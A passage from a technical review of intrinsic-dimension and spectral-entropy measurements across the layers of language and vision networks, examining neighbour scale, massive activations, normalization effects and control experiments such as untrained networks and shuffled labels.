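| OPT-13b | 40 | 32 | 26 | 25 | 23 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 128 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 128 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| WavLM-base-plus | 12 | 2, then 1 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| WavLM-large | 24 | 2, then 1 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
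| Whisper-large (encoder) | 32 | 16 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

The peak stays in the same broad part of each network, but its exact layer is uncertain. It moves by four layers in Pythia-410m and in Whisper, where the curve is nearly flat around the peak. Relative to network depth, it moves most in WavLM-base-plus, from layer 9 to layer 6 of 12. Claims about the exact peak layer therefore need more support than claims about the middle of the network. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello say the robustness is "by design", since they chose each k so that changing it would matter little.

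Reading a plateau by eye also leaves room for judgement. Both studies had Emily Cheng as first author and analysed Pythia-6.9b with 10,000 short contexts from the Pile, but the earlier one used k = 32 and the later one used k = 16. This difference is harmless if the curve keeps its shape over that range, as both studies report.

In WavLM, a model trained to fill in masked stretches of speech, the early and late layers behaved so differently as k varied that no single value suited both. The team used k = 2 for the first five layers of the smaller version and the first eight layers of the larger one, and k = 1 for all later layers.

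Changing k partway through a curve can create a step in it. Suppose every layer of a network contained the same 50-dimensional cube of 32,000 points. Doimo's figures imply that the curve would rise from 30 to 34 if k were 16 in the early layers and 1 in the later ones. The change in WavLM is also towards a smaller k, so it could add to a rise in the middle of the network.

Halving or doubling both values of k does not test for such a step, because k still changes at the same place. When the team doubled k for WavLM-base-plus, the peak was at layer 6, the first layer after the change. A step would put the peak there, though one result in one model may be a coincidence. Computing the whole curve at k = 1 and then at k = 2 would be a fairer test.

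Using k = 1 is also a problem because GRIDE is then identical to TwoNN, its most noise-sensitive form, and there is no smaller k to show whether the estimate has levelled off. The study also doesn't explain what halving k = 1 meant.

Some newer methods vary the neighbourhood even more. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* describes a form of GRIDE in which every point has its own k. This makes sense for a single cloud whose density varies. In a comparison of layers, however, it would be hard to tell whether the estimate changed because the representations differed or because the method had selected different neighbourhoods.

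### ResNet-152 from the 2nd neighbour to the 512th

Doimo tested a much wider range of k at eight stages of ResNet-152, from the raw pixels to the output, using 90,000 ImageNet pictures (300 from each of 300 classes). For GRIDE, Doimo kept all the pictures and compared the 1st neighbour with the 2nd, the 2nd with the 4th and so on, up to the 256th with the 512th.

The only way to widen TwoNN's neighbourhoods is to discard data, so for TwoNN Doimo halved the sample repeatedly, down to about 350 pictures.

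GRIDE and TwoNN gave similar estimates throughout, though TwoNN was less stable across scales at layer 34, where the estimate peaks. Since GRIDE at k = 1 is the same as TwoNN, the agreement mainly shows that raising the neighbour rank and thinning the data have the same effect, and does not independently confirm the rise and fall.

Both estimators gave lower values as the neighbourhoods grew, and the values fell most where they were highest, so the hump in ResNet-152 is lower at larger scales. The 50-dimensional cube shows the same decline without any noise or change in dimension, so edge effects alone might explain the decline. Fine variation that drops out at larger distances would also lower the estimate, and the scale analysis cannot separate these two explanations.

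At the peak, the plateau method has the same weakness as the subsampling test. If the dimension there were 100, the 512th neighbour would be only about 6% farther away than the 1st. For the final comparison across layers, Doimo used the 2nd and 4th neighbours everywhere instead of looking for a plateau in each layer.

### When neighbours stop sharing a word

In language models, changing k can change what the estimate describes. Osman and colleagues showed this by running GRIDE at six values of k, from 16 to 512, on their sets of 10,000 passages with different numbers of final nouns. Their k is the rank of the farther neighbour, so their k = 64 is equivalent to Cheng and colleagues' k = 32.

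The point at which the change happens follows from counting. Let N passages contain n distinct nouns, each equally often. Each noun then ends m = N/n passages, and every passage has m − 1 others with the same final noun. If passages that share a noun lie closest together, the nearest m − 1 neighbours all share it and the m-th does not. The farther of GRIDE's two neighbours therefore first has a different noun when k = m, or

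n = N/k.

The nearer neighbour has rank k/2, so it first has a different noun when k/2 = m, or n = 2N/k. For N = 10,000 and k = 128, the crossover begins near 78 nouns and ends near 156. Three of the datasets show what this means in practice:

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | same noun | same noun | how one noun varies with context |
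| 100 | 100 | same noun | different noun | a mixture |
| 250 | 40 | different noun | different noun | how nouns differ from one another |

If this account is right, only the ratio k/m should matter. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against that ratio in four layers of Qwen3-8B, and the curves for all six values of k fell onto one line, which rose through k/m = 1, though the last layer was somewhat noisier. They had no adjustable parameter to improve the fit. The same crossover appeared with the MLE, in seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and when the final words included verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names. The result is unusually solid for this field, although all the passages came from English Wikipedia.

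Estimates were low before the crossover and high after it. Before it, datasets with fewer nouns had higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that this is because each noun then has more passages, which reveal more of the ways its context can vary. Edge effects may be a simpler explanation. The nearest 128 neighbours take in most of a cluster of 200 passages and so reach its edges, which lowers the estimate, but they are only a small part of a cluster of 10,000. After the crossover, datasets with more nouns had higher estimates, until the effect levelled off. At k = 512, the curves for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical.

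#### A second peak near the output

The counting argument assumes that passages with the same noun stay close together. To check this, Osman and colleagues measured what share of each passage's m − 1 nearest neighbours ended in the same noun. The share was close to 100% in the early and middle layers. It fell in the last layers, to between 20% and 40% for the datasets with many distinct nouns.

This loosening can bend a curve upward near the crossover. In the dataset with 100 nouns at k = 128, the 64th neighbour shares the noun and the 128th does not. For neighbours of such high rank, the ratio of their distances is close to 2^(1/d), where d is the dimension. If a gap between clusters puts the two neighbours at distances of 10 and 13, the ratio is 1.3 and the estimated dimension is about 2.6. If the clusters then loosen and the gap closes, so that the distances become 12.2 and 13, the ratio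 falls to 1.066 and the estimate rises to about 11.

The curves for Qwen3-8B follow this pattern. At each k, the dataset at the crossover has low estimates in early layers, like the datasets with few nouns. In later layers its estimates are high, like those of the datasets with many nouns, and they form a sharp second peak near the output that the other datasets lack. Osman and colleagues call this peak an artifact of the crossover. It is a misread quantity rather than a procedure artifact, because the clusters do loosen but the rise does not mean that the representations vary in more independent directions.

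The central peak, by contrast, appeared both before and after the crossover and was fairly stable across all six values of k. This is a stronger test than halving and doubling, because k varies by a factor of 32 and nobody selected the values for their flatness. The peak also appeared when neighbours shared their final noun, so differences between final words cannot be its only cause. However, Osman and colleagues judged the peak's stability from the plots and did not measure how much its height or position changed.

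Ordinary text probably mixes the two situations, because some words are far more common than others. About one English word in twenty is "the", so around 500 of 10,000 snippets cut off at random would end in it. The 32nd and 64th neighbours of such a snippet can both end in "the", whereas for a word that ends only ten snippets, both must end in a different word. GRIDE combines all these points into one estimate per layer. As clusters loosen in the last layers, some words will switch from one situation to the other, which might contribute to the second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw in all five of their models. Recomputing those curves without same-word neighbours would test this.

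The number of samples also matters. Five times as many snippets would contain about five times as many examples of each word, so at the same k, more of a snippet's neighbours would end in the same word as it does. A larger sample can therefore change what the estimate measures as well as its accuracy.

#### Nouns and prepositions

Osman and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. They compared 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, using Qwen3-8B and k = 128. The nouns had clearly higher estimates in nearly every layer. A reader could mistakenly conclude that nouns have richer meanings and need more dimensions.

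But the passages contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, an average of fewer than four passages per noun and about 230 per preposition. For a passage ending in a typical noun, both of the neighbours GRIDE used had to end in other nouns, whereas for a passage ending in a typical preposition, both could end in the same preposition. The comparison was therefore between differences among nouns and differences among contexts.

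The team then matched the two groups, with 25 different words in each and 400 passages per word, so that in either group both of a passage's neighbours could share its final word. Prepositions now had the higher estimates across the layers, reversing the original order. The reversal shows that vocabulary size produced the original difference, but not that prepositions are inherently more complex, since matching also restricted the comparison to 25 nouns.

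### Three estimators with a thousand neighbours

*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) used far larger neighbourhoods. It estimated the intrinsic dimension around each of 2,000 excerpts from the Pile, using the excerpt's 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts. Each excerpt had at most 100 tokens, stopped at the end of a sentence, and was represented by its last token. That token was usually one of a few punctuation marks, so differences between last tokens should matter much less than in the noun experiments.

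The team compared the MLE with two other estimators in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses the angles between neighbours, measured from the centre of their group. These angles get closer to 90° as the dimension rises. The full correlation integral (FCI) moves all the neighbours onto a sphere around that centre and uses the distances between pairs.

These are the average estimates for Pythia at an early, a middle and a late layer:

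| Estimator | Layer 2 | Layer 16 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 38.3 | 108.1 | 77.1 |
| FCI | 40.6 | 135.3 | 97.3 |
| MLE | 17.5 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

All three estimates rise and then fall, but by very different amounts. From layer 2 to layer 16, FCI more than triples, while the MLE rises by a little over 50%. In the other two models, ESS also rises towards the middle and then falls or levels off. FCI rises too, but in Qwen it is highest at the late layer, so whether Qwen's profile falls after the middle depends on the estimator. The MLE curves are flatter in all three models.

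The flat MLE curves are expected, since the MLE underestimates high dimensions even with this many points. In a test on a 100-dimensional Gaussian cloud, also with 15,000 reference points, its estimate was far below 100.

ESS and FCI are less independent than they look, because both depend on the angles between neighbours. If the neighbours are at similar distances from their centre, the average squared cosine between two of them is about one over the participation ratio, so an angle-based estimate is close to a linear dimension of the neighbourhood. The strong rise in ESS and FCI may therefore reflect variance spreading more evenly over many directions. Schulte and Rügamer also interpret the hump this way.

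The team chose k = 1,000 mainly because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates. At that setting, increasing the reference set from 12,000 to 15,000 excerpts changed the median ESS estimate in Pythia's layer 16 by only 2.5%. But Domenichelli and colleagues caution that a stable estimate is not necessarily local. A thousand neighbours are a fifteenth of the larger reference set. In an evenly filled 100-dimensional ball, a concentric ball containing a fifteenth of the points would have 97% of the full radius, and even in 20 dimensions it would have 87%. Where intrinsic dimension peaks, the neighbourhoods may therefore extend across most of the point cloud.

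They also varied k from 10 to 3,000 neighbours in Pythia and Qwen, and measured how well grammatical and other features of an excerpt, such as its length and share of nouns, predicted its estimated dimension. Predictions were generally best in the middle layers at every k, although some late layers in Pythia did as well or better when k was very large. Features can predict the estimates well in layers where the estimates are not highest, so this result does not show whether the rise and fall keeps its shape across that range of k.

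## Extreme activations, the choice of tokens and normalization

Studies of language models disagree about whether the middle layers form a peak or a valley. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in estimated dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer found a matching peak in spectral entropy. But Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Layer by Layer* that spectral entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers near the output. Both results include Pythia models. The conflict comes mainly from the choice of tokens. A few extreme activations, usually on the first token of a text, produce the valley, and most studies of intrinsic dimension leave that token out.

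### The entropy valley

Skean and colleagues used the tokens of a single text as their point cloud, so a text of 100 tokens gives 100 points in each layer. They call the spectral entropy of this cloud "prompt entropy". On texts from WikiText, it fell sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. It stayed high in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and changed less across the layers of Mamba, which uses a running memory instead of attention. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the valley in the middle layers was deeper in the larger ones. An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture also had a valley.

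Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as a bottleneck, in which models that predict the next token filter out detail halfway through the network. Each part of a transformer layer computes an update from a normalized copy of its input, then adds the update to the original input, forming a running sum called the residual stream. Skean and colleagues found that entropy fell markedly after these additions, whereas the normalized copies and the updates often showed only mild compression. They concluded that the additions filter out noise.

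*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines these as activations that are above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations occupied only two of the 4,096 coordinates and appeared only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged abruptly in layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrank.

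### How one token can lower the entropy

The largest eigenvalue of an uncentred cloud is the largest sum of squared projections onto any single direction. Projecting onto the direction of the first token therefore gives a lower bound. Let M be the squared length of the first token's representation, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and θᵢ the angle between token i and the first token. Then

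λ₁ ≥ M + Σ ‖xᵢ‖² cos²θᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other tokens. All the eigenvalues together add up to M + R, so the first one has a share of at least M/(M + R), whatever the angles are. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove this and derive an upper limit on the entropy from it.

If 100 tokens have mutually perpendicular representations, one of length 1,000 and the rest of length 1, then one eigenvalue is 1,000,000 and the other 99 are 1. The participation ratio (PR) is about 1.0002 and the entropy is about 0.0015. Without the long token, the PR is 99 and the entropy is ln 99, or about 4.6.

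A nearest-neighbour estimate would hardly change. Suppose the 99 ordinary tokens form a less regular cloud, with an average log ratio of 0.10, which gives an estimated dimension of 10. (Perpendicular points of equal length are all equally far apart, which would make the TwoNN estimate infinite.) The long token is too far away to be among their nearest neighbours, so their ratios stay the same. Its own two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it, so its log ratio is close to zero. Including it lowers the average from 0.10 to 0.099 and raises the estimate to 10.1.

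The depth of the valley can also depend on the length of the text. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, its share of the total is at least 99% in a text of 100 tokens, but is only guaranteed to be at least 50% in a text of 10,000. At a ratio of 1,000, both texts would have an entropy near zero.

### Evidence that massive activations cause the valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Entropy dropped in the same layers where the first token's representation suddenly became very long. They found similar patterns for code, web text and harder mathematics problems. Changes in the representation's length from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models). This correlation is weaker evidence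 than it seems because the length changes abruptly in only a few layers of each model, and those layers largely determine the result. Llama-3-8B was an outlier because its first token's representation was very long in almost every layer, leaving few changes to correlate.

The close match between the theorem and the measurements is a better argument. For 100 texts in Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues calculated the highest entropy that the tokens' lengths and angles would allow. In the middle layers, the measured entropy was almost equal to this limit, so the long first token alone is enough to explain how low the entropy is there.

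They also intervened in the models. In Llama-3-8B, the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, creates the massive activation. They removed that block's contribution to the first token only. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the first token's representation remained within twice the length of the others. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations develop in several stages, and the valley disappeared only when the team blocked all of them. Clipping the largest values in Pythia-410M also raised the entropy. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the text and the theorem agree that entropy rises.)

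Removing massive activations can also damage the model. Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, and the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values had almost no effect. The intervention in Llama-3-8B may therefore have changed the other tokens in ways unrelated to the length of the first token's vector. A simpler test would leave the model intact and drop the first token from the cloud before computing the entropy.

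The valley depends on how long the first token's vector is compared with the others. In Gemma-7B, all token vectors start out very long, but the first stays long while the others shrink, which also produces a valley.

This explanation accounts for the finding about residual connections more simply than noise filtering does. Normalization gives all tokens similar lengths, so no token dominates the normalized copies. Only a few layers create massive activations, so most updates contain none. The residual stream carries the long token through the middle layers, so the entropy is low after each addition.

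### Whether the other tokens lose information

Both teams describe the valley as compression. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write that the middle layers keep high-level context in a few dominant directions and discard redundancies. The theorem doesn't imply this. In the example with 100 tokens, the 99 ordinary ones stay perpendicular to one another and are just as easy to tell apart, even though the entropy is almost zero.

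Tests of what the representations contain are also evidence against a severe loss of information. Skean and colleagues found that the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average across 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that simple classifiers worked best on representations from 25% to 75% of the way through the network, where the entropy is lowest. They call this combination paradoxical, but the two findings are compatible if the low entropy mainly describes one token and the rest of the text remains well represented.

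The valley has thus been misread. Training does create it, and the length of the first token's vector does change, but the entropy of the whole text does not measure how many directions the other tokens use.

### Tokens from one text or last tokens from many

The same network can have both a valley and a peak. Both studies include Pythia-6.9B and use the same entropy formula.

| Choice | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Schulte and Rügamer |
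|---|---|---|
| Points in the cloud | all tokens of one text | last tokens of 10,000 texts |
| First token included | yes | no |
| Mean subtracted | no | yes |
| Entropy in the middle layers | valley | peak |

Subtracting the mean would not remove the valley. In the example with 100 tokens, the long token shifts the mean by 10 units, a hundredth of its length. After centring, the long token is still 990 units from the mean in that direction and the other tokens are 10 units away on the other side, so the PR remains close to 1. To remove the valley, researchers have to remove the long token or equalize the lengths.

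Centring affects last-token clouds differently, and its effect depends on the model. If the representations have equal lengths, their average cosine similarity (about 0.8 in Pythia and 0.2 in Llama) is also the share of their squared length that belongs to the common mean. Call this share a. If the rest of the variation is perpendicular to the mean, then

uncentred entropy = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + (1 − a) × centred entropy.

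With a = 0.8, a rise from 3 to 5 in the centred entropy becomes a rise from 1.1 to 1.5 in the uncentred entropy. With a = 0.2, it becomes a rise from 2.9 to 4.5. The average cosine changed little across most layers, so leaving out the centring step would shrink Pythia's hump to about a fifth of its height but would not turn it into a valley.

The result depends on the measure as well as the point cloud. A single token with a very large norm should barely affect a nearest-neighbour estimate on the tokens of one text. Measurements with GRIDE on 1,024 tokens at a time in Llama-3-8B show a peak in estimated dimension in the early to middle layers. Within a single text, the estimated dimension can therefore be high where the entropy is low.

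#### Averaging the tokens of a text

Some studies represent a text by the average of all its tokens. Skean and colleagues did so for a second measure they call dataset entropy. If the average includes the first token and that token's vector is long, it can distort every point in the cloud.

In the example with 100 tokens, the long token adds 10 units to the average in a fixed direction. The ordinary tokens together add only about 0.1 units, because they point in different directions. Every text in the collection therefore gets the same large offset, and without centring the entropy would again be close to zero.

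Centring removes the offset completely only if it is the same for every text, but a text with 200 tokens would have an offset of 5 units instead of 10. If texts differ in length, their average representations would differ mostly along one direction, according to the number of tokens. That direction would dominate the distances between texts and lower both the TwoNN estimate and the PR. Leaving the first token out of the average would prevent this, provided no other token has massive activations.

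#### When the last token is extreme

Last-token clouds exclude the first token, but they may still include some massive activations. In Mistral-7B, Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on punctuation marks and on words such as "and", "from" and "of". Cheng and colleagues cut their snippets after 20 tokens, so some snippets must end on such tokens.

Suppose 5% of the last tokens have an activation of 1,000 in one coordinate, and the rest have activations near zero there. The variance of that coordinate is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000², or 47,500. If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their combined variance is only about 1,000. The PR would fall to almost 1, even after centring. TwoNN would change much less if the extreme tokens had similar values, because the nearest neighbours of each token, extreme or ordinary, would be in its own group.

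This probably did not happen on a large scale in Schulte and Rügamer's data, because the entropy they measured in Mistral-7B rose in the early layers instead of collapsing. The risk is greater in Domenichelli and colleagues' data, where most last tokens are punctuation marks. The risk also depends on the model. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only on the first token.

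### Long tokens, constant offsets and highly variable coordinates

Large activations affect the measures differently depending on where they occur. Suppose 100 points vary in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, so the PR is 10. The table gives the approximate results of adding an eleventh coordinate with extreme values.

| Values in the added coordinate | Uncentred PR | Centred PR | TwoNN |
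|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for one point, zero for the rest | 1 | 1 | almost unchanged |
| 1,000 for every point | 1 | 10 | unchanged |
| random, with a standard deviation of 1,000 | 1 | 1 | falls to just above 1 |

A constant value adds nothing to the distance between two points, so it does not affect TwoNN, and centring restores the PR. In the last row, one long direction dominates the distances, as in the earlier long-box example.

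Real massive activations fall between the last two rows. Sun and colleagues call them nearly constant because their variation is small compared with their average. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 across 100 texts, and the second averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. But ordinary activations in the same layer had standard deviations of only about 0.5. In a centred cloud of these extreme tokens, the two massive coordinates would have a combined variance of about 26,800, or about 96% of the total, compared with about 1,000 for all the other coordinates together.

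In LLaMA2-13B, by contrast, the two largest activations had standard deviations of only 14.6 and 8.0, so they would account for around 10% of the centred variance. A massive activation can therefore be a harmless constant in one model and dominate the distances in another.

An "outlier feature" is a coordinate that has large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues used an existing definition to count coordinates with magnitudes above 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these contained the massive activations. Because outlier features are large on many tokens, they can affect last-token clouds too. Their effect on nearest-neighbour estimates depends on how much they vary between texts, not on their average size.

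### A collapse in the number of principal components

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted principal components in a third type of cloud. They took words from complete sentences and used the representation of each word's last token, so each cloud contained words from many sentences and positions. For each layer, they computed the share of all components needed to explain between 50% and 95% of the variance.

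In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers, where very few components were enough to explain even 95% of the variance, and rose again only in the very last layers. In BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declined gradually with depth. The collapse coincided with extreme activations. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B was only 30 to 40.

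The low figure for Llama-3-8B seems to conflict with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found a massive activation in that model. The likely explanation is how the models mark the start of a text. By default, the Llama and Gemma tokenizers put a special marker before the first word. This marker receives the massive activation and is never one of the words studied. GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia normally have no such marker, so the first word of each sentence receives the massive activation instead. If Li and Subramani used the default settings, this would explain most of the split between the models, though OLMo-2 is less clear.

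A few first words would be enough to make a single component explain nearly all the variance, even if the other words had not changed. If one word in twenty opens its sentence and has an activation of 8,000 in one coordinate, the variance of that coordinate is about 3 million. The TwoNN estimate should be much less affected, since the other words would keep their neighbours. But if the extreme coordinate varies among all the words, the TwoNN estimate should collapse too. Recomputing the component counts without the first word of each sentence would show which explanation is right.

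As in the entropy valley, the model can retain the information even when the count collapses. Li and Subramani trained simple classifiers to identify grammatical features such as tense and number, and for English, accuracy stayed near 90% to 100% across the layers. Following earlier work, Li and Subramani also call the number of components an upper bound on the effective dimension, but a count at a variance threshold can fall below the true dimension, as the PR can.

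### Normalization inside the network

Most language models normalize each token's representation before passing it to an attention or feed-forward block. A common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the representation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain, and usually adds a learned constant. Llama and Mistral use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average.

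Models normally leave the residual stream itself unnormalized until the end of the network, where they normalize it once before predicting the next token. Many programs store this normalized result as the last layer, so the last point on a curve can describe normalized representations while all the earlier points describe unnormalized ones.

Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots of distance, length and angle for this reason. At that layer, the average length of the last-token representations jumps in Llama and Mistral and drops sharply in Pythia, and the distances between neighbours change in the same direction. In Pythia, the average cosine similarity also falls abruptly. A uniform change in length would leave the estimated dimension the same, but dividing each representation by its own length can change it, since the divisor varies from point to point. The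 learned gains can also stretch some coordinates more than others.

Normalization can remove a dimension, but it can also raise the estimate. If points fill a three-dimensional ball, dividing each one by its length puts them all on the surface of a sphere, which has two dimensions. In the example with 100 tokens, normalization shortens the long token from 1,000 to 1, and the uncentred PR rises from about 1 to 100 even though no token has gained any information.

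The final normalization could therefore end an entropy valley by itself, but it is probably not the main cause of the recovery. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the norms of ordinary tokens begin to grow 40% to 60% of the way through the network. The ratio of the first token's norm to those of the other tokens falls from more than 1,000 to less than 10 in the last layers. Sun and colleagues likewise found that massive activations shrink over several layers near the output.

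The effect on estimated dimension is harder to judge. If only the last plotted point rises or falls, the normalization may be the cause, but a trend over several layers needs another explanation. The second peak that Cheng and colleagues found near the output could be of either kind. Plotting the last layer before and after the final normalization would show how much the normalization contributes.

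### Normalization during the analysis

Researchers can also normalize representations before measuring them. Some of these operations leave the results unchanged, while others amount to measuring a different cloud.

| Operation | Ratios of neighbour distances | Variance shares after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean of the cloud | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rotate the whole cloud | unchanged | unchanged |
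| Multiply everything by one number | unchanged | unchanged |
| Divide each point by its own length | can change | can change |
| Give every coordinate the same variance | can change | can change |

Rescaling every coordinate to variance 1 replaces the covariance matrix with the correlation matrix. This shrinks an outlier coordinate, whose variance might have been a million, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, and the result depends on the choice of axes.

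For example, standardizing two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 gives a PR of 2. If the cloud is first rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates have a variance of 50.5 and their correlation is 0.98. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are then 1.98 and 0.02, so the PR after standardizing is 1.02.

Karasan adjusted the weights around the residual stream so that the rotated language models behaved as before. In models with RMSNorm, any rotation preserves the model's behaviour once the gains have been absorbed into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, so the rotation must also preserve that average. Karasan checked that the rotated models still produced the same tokens and assigned them nearly the same probabilities.

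Parallel analysis is sensitive to rotation because shuffling removes the correlations between coordinates but keeps their variances, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled copy are roughly those variances. For the cloud with variances of 100 and 1, the copy's eigenvalues are about 100 and 1. Neither real eigenvalue clearly exceeds its counterpart, so the count is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the copy's eigenvalues are both about 50.5. The first real eigenvalue is still 100, well above its counterpart, so the count is 1.

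In Karasan's full procedure, which also standardized the coordinates, rotation often changed the number of components, but only slightly. The counts were typically around 39 and changed by a median of 2. Across the four models with RMSNorm, the count changed in a median of 76% of texts after rotation, compared with 6% when only the random shuffling changed. An error of two components would not create a large hump. However, Karasan examined only three depths in each model and combined their results, so the experiment does not show how rotation would affect a whole profile.

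Rotation does not affect TwoNN, GRIDE, the PR or spectral entropy, but another symmetry would change these measures in many image classifiers. Karasan mentions this symmetry, which was known from earlier work and applies to networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If all the weights going into one such unit and its constant term are multiplied by 1,000, and the weights leaving it are divided by 1,000, the network computes exactly the same function, but the unit's variance is a million times larger.

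If that unit is in a fully connected layer, it can become the long direction that dominates all distances. TwoNN and the PR would then both fall towards 1 in that layer, although the pointwise dimension would stay the same. In a convolutional layer, the same adjustment stretches a whole channel, which may vary in many directions, so the estimates might not fall as far.

VGG-16 has units of this kind, so the function it computes does not determine its curve of estimated dimension. Someone could rescale the weights to lower the estimate in one layer without changing any prediction. The hump is still not an accident, since Ansuini and colleagues found similar curves in several trained networks whose weights had not been rescaled by hand. But it reflects the scales that training gives to different units as well as the information they carry.

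### The missing test

None of the studies discussed here re-estimates intrinsic dimension across a language model's layers after scaling all representations to the same length or after removing outlier coordinates. Either test would need only the stored representations from an existing experiment.

Equalizing the lengths of the representations would show how much of the rise comes from differences in those lengths between texts. It would also bring the cloud closer to the next block's input, which is normalized. Researchers should report the profile both with and without centring the cloud first, since a large common offset affects how much each point's direction changes.

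Removing outliers would test the stretching explanation more directly. It would be better to remove the few principal components with the largest variance than individual coordinates, because removing coordinates would again make the result depend on the axes. If a few long directions lower the estimates in the early layers, removing them should raise those estimates most and flatten the rise. If the hump keeps its shape, these directions are unlikely to be its main cause.

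The closest existing evidence comes from Domenichelli and colleagues. Their full correlation integral removes differences in the neighbours' distances from their common centre, but its estimate for Pythia-6.9B still rose steeply towards the middle layers, so those differences are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The effect of outlier coordinates remains untested, because an extremely variable coordinate would still dominate the neighbours' directions after this step.

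## What untrained networks, shuffled text and random labels show

Control experiments change the network or its data, whereas removing outliers or equalizing lengths changes the measurement. Researchers keep the estimator, the number of samples and the layer widths the same, and remove either what the network has learned or the structure in its data. If the hump disappears, the measuring procedure alone cannot have produced it, though the estimator could still be measuring something other than intrinsic dimension.

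### Networks with random weights

Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated intrinsic dimension was nearly flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16. Training raised the estimates substantially in the middle layers and lowered the estimate in the last hidden layer, producing a hump. They saw the same pattern in a VGG-16 adapted to CIFAR-10, using 500 images from each of its ten classes.

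They explain the flat curve by treating each random layer as roughly a rotation, which preserves distances and therefore passes on the low estimate of the input. That cannot be the general rule. In an untrained ResNet-152, Doimo found that the estimate fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18. The results of Recanatesi and colleagues differ again:

| Untrained network | Images | Method | Curve before training |
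|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | TwoNN | nearly flat |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | GRIDE, 2nd and 4th neighbours | falls from 45 to 18 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | local, from neighbour distances | rises almost steadily |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | global, from paths through a graph | rises and falls |

None of the three curves based on near neighbours has a hump, which is good evidence that these estimators do not produce one from just any deep stack of layers. The graph-based curve does have a hump before training, so that hump comes from the architecture, the images or the method.

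In the trained ResNet-152, the estimate at the output was around 20, close to the 18 in the untrained network, so the low value at the end of the fall is not in itself a sign of learning. The peak does indicate learning, and it formed within the first 8 to 13 of 90 passes through the training images. Doimo compared the same two neighbour ranks at every stage, so a change of scale cannot explain the peak.

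Untrained networks are an incomplete test of the estimator, however. In the untrained VGG-16, the estimate stays near its low input value in every layer, so the control never tests TwoNN on a point cloud like the one at the trained peak, where a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. An error that appears only in such clouds would affect the trained network's estimate without showing up in the control.

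Comparing one network at different stages of training partly avoids this problem. Doimo did this with the large version of Image GPT, a 48-layer model that generates pictures one pixel at a time. At the end of training, its profile has two peaks. The first, around layer 12, was complete after 260,000 training steps, before the second had appeared. Over the next 740,000 steps, the estimate at layer 41 rose from 24.3 to 28, while the minimum between the peaks fell from 25 to 24.2. These changes are small, but if the estimator or the layer widths produced the hump, a second peak should not appear late in training.

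### Training on shuffled labels

Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST digits and trained their small network until it had memorized them and made no errors on the training images. It could not do better than chance on new images because no pattern connected image to label. The estimated dimension grew considerably in the second half of this network, almost reaching the maximum that the ten output units allow, whereas it fell when the network was trained with the correct labels.

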